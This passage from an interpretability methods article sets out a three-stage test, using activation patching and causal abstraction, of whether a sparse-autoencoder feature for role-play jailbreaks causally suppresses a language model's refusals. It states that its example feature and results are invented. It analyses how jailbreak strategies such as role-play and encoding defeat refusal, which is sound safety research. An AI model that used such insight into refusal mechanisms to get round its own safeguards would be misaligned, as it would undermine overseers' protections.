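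In a hypothetical model, an activation has two entries. It is (2, 0) for a request written as a story and (0, 0) for the plain version of that request. No later layer uses the first entry, but the model refuses if the second becomes negative. The model normally refuses the plain version because of information elsewhere in the network.

Now patch the story with the plain request's value along **v** = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the activations is (−2, 0), and its part along **v** is (−1, −1). The patched activation is

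(2, 0) + (−1, −1) = (1, −1)

The second entry is now negative and the model refuses. The patch used a difference in the first entry, which has no effect on the answer, to change the second, which has nothing to do with stories. So **v** only appears to carry the story's effect on refusal.

Replacing the whole activation with (0, 0) would expose the error, because the model would keep answering. Patching either entry alone would also have no effect. An experimenter should suspect a dormant path when patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

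The comparison can also show that a feature accounts for too little of a change in behaviour. Che and Li asked Gemma questions that used either an entity's common name or a rare alias. Its answers were 11.2 percentage points more accurate with the common name. Copying the full activation from the common-name question to the alias question recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the strength of the feature for known names recovered none.

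The illusion that Makelov and colleagues studied arises inside the MLP, where some differences between activations disappear before they reach the residual stream. According to Che and Li, Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream itself. It is therefore safer to patch a suspected strategy feature there, though Che and Li warn that even natural feature values can combine into an activation that no real prompt produces.

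## How to test one claimed strategy concept

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature, and the examples that activate it most strongly are all role-play jailbreaks. To test whether it is a strategy concept, the researcher needs to check when the feature fires, whether suppressing it restores refusal, and whether adding it to a plain request is enough to make the model answer. The three-stage test proposed below combines controls from earlier studies with standards from published benchmarks. The feature and all its results are invented.

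### Stage one: when the feature fires

Before looking at any new prompts, the researcher writes down when the feature should fire if the label is correct. If the label is "role-play", the feature should fire whenever a prompt asks the model to play a character, even for a harmless purpose. If the label is "role-play as a disguise", it should fire only when the character disguises a request the model would otherwise refuse. The researcher also decides in advance which tokens to measure and how strong the feature must be to count as active. Otherwise it is easy to pick the settings that make the label look best.

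The prompts combine each of five ways of asking (plain, role-play, fiction, persuasion and encoding) with each of eight subjects, six harmful and two harmless. Six wordings for each way of asking and ten requests for each subject make 5 × 8 × 6 × 10 = 2,400 prompts. A few extra prompts contain a familiar role-play phrase without assigning a role, for example by asking the model to correct the phrase's spelling.

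The researcher sets aside two harmful subjects, one harmless subject, and two wordings for each way of asking. That leaves 1,000 prompts for choosing the feature and its threshold. Of the rest, 300 have both a new subject and a new wording, and 1,100 have only one of these.

This follows *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate the facts a model knows about one thing, such as a city's country and its language. One version of the test puts new entities, such as new cities, in familiar sentence templates, and another puts familiar entities in new templates. Features from early layers tended to fail on new entities, which a test on familiar ones could have missed.

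The table shows how often four different features might fire.

| Prompt | Fraud feature | Template feature | Role-play feature | Role-play-as-disguise feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play about fraud, familiar wording | 90% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| Role-play about fraud, new wording | 88% | 7% | 86% | 84% |
| Role-play about violence, new wording | 4% | 6% | 85% | 83% |
| Plain request about fraud | 87% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
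| Harmless role-play, new wording | 2% | 5% | 84% | 6% |
| Familiar role-play phrase without a role | 2% | 91% | 8% | 3% |

All four features fire on the familiar role-play prompts about fraud, so those prompts alone can't distinguish them. Testing new wordings identifies the template feature, and changing the topic identifies the fraud feature. Only harmless role-play prompts distinguish the remaining two. Either could turn out to be a strategy concept, but they need different labels. Below, the researcher's feature behaves like the one in the "role-play" column.

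Averages over the whole grid can hide a feature that needs a particular combination. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 on role-play about fraud and 0 on role-play about violence, plain requests about fraud and plain requests about violence. Its average is 2.5 higher for role-play than for plain requests, and also 2.5 higher for fraud than for violence. Either figure alone would suggest the wrong label. The interaction exposes the problem:

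(role-play fraud − plain fraud) − (role-play violence − plain violence) = (5 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 5

For a feature that responds equally to role-play on both topics, the interaction is zero.

### Stage two: whether suppressing it restores refusal

A feature can pass all of these checks and still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, the researcher first has to say what the model is supposed to do with the feature. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, offer a common language for this, which covers activation patching, steering and SAEs. The researcher writes the supposed mechanism as a small causal model, then checks whether the network responds to changes in the same way. For role-play, the small model could be

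refuse = H and not R and not D

where H means that the request registers as harmful, R that the prompt assigns a role, and D that it uses some other disguise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the general condition, which in slightly different letters is

τ(Run(N_i)) = Run(A_ω(i))

Here N is the network, A is the small model, i is a change to the network, and ω(i) is the matching change to the small model. The function τ translates the network's state into the small model's variables. The condition holds if changing the network and translating the result gives the same outcome as making the matching change in the small model.

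In this case, the researcher patches the feature's value from one prompt into another. If the value comes from a plain request, the matching change in the small model sets R to "no". *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, scores such experiments by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network's output matches the small model's. It also fixes the pairs of prompts in advance, because the choice of the second prompt largely determines what the experiment tests.

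| Prompt being run | Source of the feature's value | Prediction | Agreement if the feature does nothing | Agreement for the example feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreak | Same request, asked plainly | Refuse | 10% | 70% |
| Role-play jailbreak | Role-play jailbreak on another topic | Answer | 90% | 89% |
| Another kind of jailbreak | Same request, asked plainly | Answer | 88% | 82% |
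| Harmless role-play | Same question, asked plainly | Answer | 99% | 97% |

The jailbreaks all worked when the researcher first collected them, but the model refuses some of them on a second run because it samples its words at random. The researcher therefore has to rerun them with and without the patch. Comparing the patched run with the original 100% success rate would credit the feature with refusals that would have happened anyway.

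Suppressing the feature raises refusals from 10% to 70% on role-play jailbreaks and from 12% to 18% on other jailbreaks. The difference between the two rises is

(70 − 10) − (18 − 12) = 54 percentage points

An overall accuracy score would be less informative. If the four rows had equal weight, a feature that does nothing would agree with about 72% of the predictions, because the small model predicts a change in only one row. Giving that row half the weight lowers its score to about 51%, compared with 80% for the example feature. Mueller and colleagues similarly balance their tests of city attributes, so that half of the patches should change the answer and half should not.

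Huang and colleagues measure these two requirements separately. In one example, the model completes a sentence about which continent Paris is in, while the experimenter patches in the continent feature from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to Asia. When the experimenter makes the same patch in a sentence about the language people speak in Paris, the answer should still be French. They call the share of answers that change correctly Cause and the share that correctly stay the same Iso, and average the two.

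In this test on Llama 2 7B, the SAE features scored 48.6% on new entities and 46.8% on new templates. The best method, which learned its features from examples of the desired changes, scored 60.1% and 65.6%. A method that changed nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause would be near zero and its Iso near 100%. It is therefore better to report the role-play feature's effects on role-play and on other jailbreaks separately.

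Some attributes were hard to separate by any method. For example, intervening on a feature for a city's country also tended to change its language. Role-play and fiction may also be hard to separate, since both involve invented characters. If suppressing the role-play feature also restores refusal for fiction jailbreaks, the feature may cover both strategies, in which case it would need a broader label.

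Tests on harmless role-play should measure how often the model stays in character as well as how often it refuses, because it might answer the question but stop playing the character. If the model stays in character 96% of the time without the patch and 92% with it, the loss is too small to explain a 60-point rise in refusals. If the figure fell to 30% with the patch, the feature might represent a general ability to play roles.

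### Controls for size and for shared directions

The researcher repeats the patch with 99 other features that fire on about as many role-play jailbreaks and change the activation by about as much. Rarer or weaker features would change fewer prompts, or change them less, and make the role-play feature look special. If all 99 produce a difference smaller than 54 points, the role-play feature ranks first out of 100, which would have a 1% chance of happening if it were no different from the others.

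Comparing with matched features can't rule out that the role-play feature's direction directly overlaps with the shared directions for harmfulness and refusal. If it points partly along the refusal direction, patching the feature would push the activation towards refusal even if no later layer used the information about role-play. The effect would also look specific to role-play, because the patch mostly changes activations on prompts where the feature is active.

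To separate these possibilities, the researcher repeats the experiment in two ways. The first holds the shared directions at their original values at the patched layer but lets them change in later layers. The second holds them at their original values in the later layers too.

| Shared directions | Refusals on role-play jailbreaks after the patch |
|---|---|
| Free to change | 70% |
| Held fixed at the patched layer | 62% |
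| Held fixed at the patched layer and all later layers | 25% |

Holding the directions fixed at the patched layer removes only 8 points of the 60-point rise, so little of it comes from direct overlap. Holding them fixed at later layers too removes another 37 points, which suggests that later layers use the role-play feature to adjust harmfulness or refusal. The remaining 15 points come by some other route, or through a shared direction that the researcher has missed. This division is rough because the routes may interact.

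If refusals had fallen to 12% in the second row, the patch would have done little more than push the model towards refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions differ by topic, so the researcher should hold a separate harmfulness direction fixed for each topic and check that the values along these directions change when they are not held fixed.

### Stage three: whether adding it is enough

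The last stage tests sufficiency by adding the feature to plain requests and checking whether the model answers them. If the requests are harmful, a successful test would produce harmful answers. The researcher can avoid this by using a model trained to refuse a harmless subject. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) used such models, aligned to refuse questions about biology and mathematics, to measure how much jailbreaks reduce the usefulness of answers. This is easier to measure when someone can check whether an answer is right.

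Suppose such a model refuses 95% of plain mathematics questions and 15% of the same questions inside role-play. If adding the role-play feature to the plain questions lowers refusals to 55%, the feature reproduces half of the difference:

(95 − 55) / (95 − 15) = 0.5

The researcher should count coherent attempts to answer, and record separately how many are correct. Matched features are needed here as well.

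A model may not refuse mathematics the same way it refuses fraud. Algebra questions aren't harmful, so a role-play feature that works by weakening the model's representation of harmfulness could appear to have no effect on them. Before drawing a conclusion, the researcher should repeat stage two on this model and check that suppressing the feature restores its refusals inside role-play. A positive result would show only that the feature can be sufficient to overcome this kind of refusal. A negative result wouldn't overturn a clear result from stage two, because a jailbreak may depend on role-play together with something else.

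### How many prompts and how many features

A test with too few prompts can easily miss a real effect. To compare two refusal rates p₁ and p₂ in separate groups of prompts, the number needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. To tell 40% from 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94 prompts per group.

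Running the same prompts with and without the patch usually requires fewer prompts. McNemar's test suits this design and uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. If 24% of all prompts change from answered to refused with the patch and 4% change from refused to answered, refusals again rise by 20 points, and about 53 prompts would be enough to detect this with the same power.

Two things push the number up again. Detecting a 20-point difference between the rises on role-play and on other jailbreaks takes about twice as many prompts per group as detecting a single 20-point rise, because four rates contribute error instead of two. Prompts that share a request also tend to succeed or fail together. With m wordings per request and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of

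1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six wordings of each request and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2, so the test needs 188 prompts instead of 94. Adding new requests therefore helps more than adding wordings of the same few requests.

A false discovery becomes more likely as a researcher tests more features. If a researcher tested all 134 of Aswal and Hudelot's rich features at the 5% level and none had any effect, the tests would still produce about 7 false positives (134 × 0.05 = 6.7). If the tests were independent, at least one false positive would be almost certain. The Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, divides the 5% by the number of tests, giving a threshold of about 0.04% for each feature. The number of prompts needed to tell 40% from 60% then rises from 94 to about 232 per group.

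It is more efficient to search for promising features on the 1,000 development prompts and choose one before opening the held-out set, because the researcher then needs only one main test on new data. This works only if the choice is final, since testing a second feature after the first one fails would bring back the problem of multiple tests.

### Scoring whole answers and repeating the test

For the main result, the researcher should score whole answers rather than first words, since some models open with a refusal and then comply. The scoring categories should be refusal, harmless engagement with the question, harmful answer and incoherent text. Incoherent text should count against the feature, even though it prevents a harmful answer.

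Whoever scores the answers, whether a person or a language model, shouldn't know which ones come from patched runs. People should also check a random sample of a language model's scores. If the judge recognises 90% of refusals and mistakes 5% of other answers for refusals, a true rise of 60 points appears as

60 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 51 points

Errors like these make the effect look smaller if they are equally common in both conditions. But if the patch changes the model's style and the judge makes more mistakes on the new style, the effect could look larger or smaller than it is.

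The next step is to repeat the test with a second SAE, trained separately on the same model. Feature numbers don't correspond across SAEs, so the researcher looks for the new feature whose strengths best match the original's on the development prompts, then runs the held-out test. If the second SAE divides role-play among several features, the researcher can suppress them together and compare the effect with that of suppressing equally large groups of matched features. If no combination reproduces the original effect, that result may depend on how the first SAE happened to divide the activations.

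The researcher also needs a second model, preferably from another developer. Directions in two different models aren't directly comparable, so the researcher again has to match features by when they fire. Huang and colleagues recommend repeating their benchmark on each new model, because a different architecture or training method could change the results. An effect that appears in only one model can still reflect a real strategy concept in that model, but it is poor evidence about language models in general.

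### Whether flexible mappings make the test too easy

A test might fail because of a problem with the SAE. Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features were no better than the individual numbers in an activation at isolating known variables. On one multiple-choice task with Llama 3.1 8B, where the variable was the position of the correct answer, accuracy averaged over layers was 58% for SAE features, 66% for selected individual numbers, and 77% for distributed alignment search. Distributed alignment search adjusts directions until patches along them change the output as the small causal model predicts.

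It therefore makes sense to train such a direction for role-play as a comparison. If it passes the test and the SAE feature fails, the model may have a concept of role-play that the SAE has missed. Nonlinear methods are even more flexible, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that they brought substantial improvements on this kind of problem.

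A flexible enough method can find a mechanism that isn't there. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some reversible mapping will match any network to any algorithm if the mapping can take any form. They then trained nonlinear mappings on language models with random weights, using sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100%, even though the models couldn't do the task.

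Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this kind of problem to an older philosophical debate about what makes a physical system a computer. An early answer was that a system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states in the right order. Critics replied that such mappings are too easy to find, which convinced many philosophers that the criteria had to be stricter. Geiger and his co-authors argue that the best way to explore which mappings to allow is through generalization and prediction. A mapping that predicts new cases is more likely to reflect something about the network than one that only describes known cases, which could be an artefact.

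One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. Their learned mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were absent from the training sentences. An ordinary random split of the data would have missed this failure. They describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting and conclude that generalization should play a crucial role. A role-play direction should therefore have to work on topics and wordings that were absent from its training data.

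Limiting the mapping to linear functions is only a partial solution. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions, one that only detects a property of the input and one that controls the output. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared, under such a mapping, to control whether the verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and there is no reason to think the model had learned one. The equivalent for jailbreaks would join a direction that detects role-play to a direction that controls refusal. Unlike in the earlier example of a dormant path, the model could use both directions, but not together.

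They also found a more plausible-looking case in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching along a learned direction made the model act as if it had or hadn't carried a one in an addition. But when they removed the two-dimensional space that contained the direction, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random spaces of the same size. So the direction could control the answer even though addition barely depended on it. They acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal.

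An SAE feature is less exposed to this problem than a trained direction, because it isn't trained to produce refusals. But Sutter and colleagues speculate that an SAE could merge a detecting direction and a controlling direction into one feature. Holding the shared refusal and harmfulness directions fixed at the patched layer should catch the jailbreak version of such a merged feature, because the feature would lose its direct effect on refusal. A real role-play concept would keep its effect, because later layers would still respond to the role-play information. This check depends on having found the right refusal and harmfulness directions. A trained role-play direction should have to pass it too.

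### What each outcome would support

The outcomes below assume that the experiment can detect an effect. Patching the whole activation from the plain request should restore refusal, and the matched features should have much less effect. If patching the whole activation doesn't restore refusal, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong layer or tokens, and a null result for the feature would mean little.

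Fully testing whether different attacks work in different ways would also require a second strategy. The researcher could take a feature for encoding through the same stages and check whether each feature affects only its own kind of jailbreak.

| When the feature fires | What happens when the researcher suppresses it | What the result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play on all topics and in all wordings | Refusals rise on role-play jailbreaks, and much of the rise remains with the shared directions held fixed throughout | A readable strategy concept with its own route to refusal, and some support for different mechanisms |
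| Role-play on all topics and in all wordings | Refusals rise on role-play jailbreaks, but only if the shared directions can change in later layers | A readable strategy concept that works through a shared mechanism |
| Role-play on all topics and in all wordings | The rise disappears with the shared directions held fixed at the patched layer alone | No strategy concept, and some support for a shared mechanism |
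| Role-play on all topics and in all wordings | Refusals rise no more than with matched features | A readable feature with no demonstrated use, unless backup features hide its effect |
| Role-play on all topics and in all wordings | Refusals rise, but the model also stops playing harmless roles | Dependence on a general ability to play roles |
| Role-play on all topics and in all wordings | Refusals fall on prompts the model would otherwise refuse | A readable strategy concept that the model treats as a warning sign |
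| Several unrelated strategies | Refusals rise on all of them | One shared mechanism |
| Role-play on some topics or in some wordings only | Refusals rise only on those prompts | Different mechanisms, even within one strategy |
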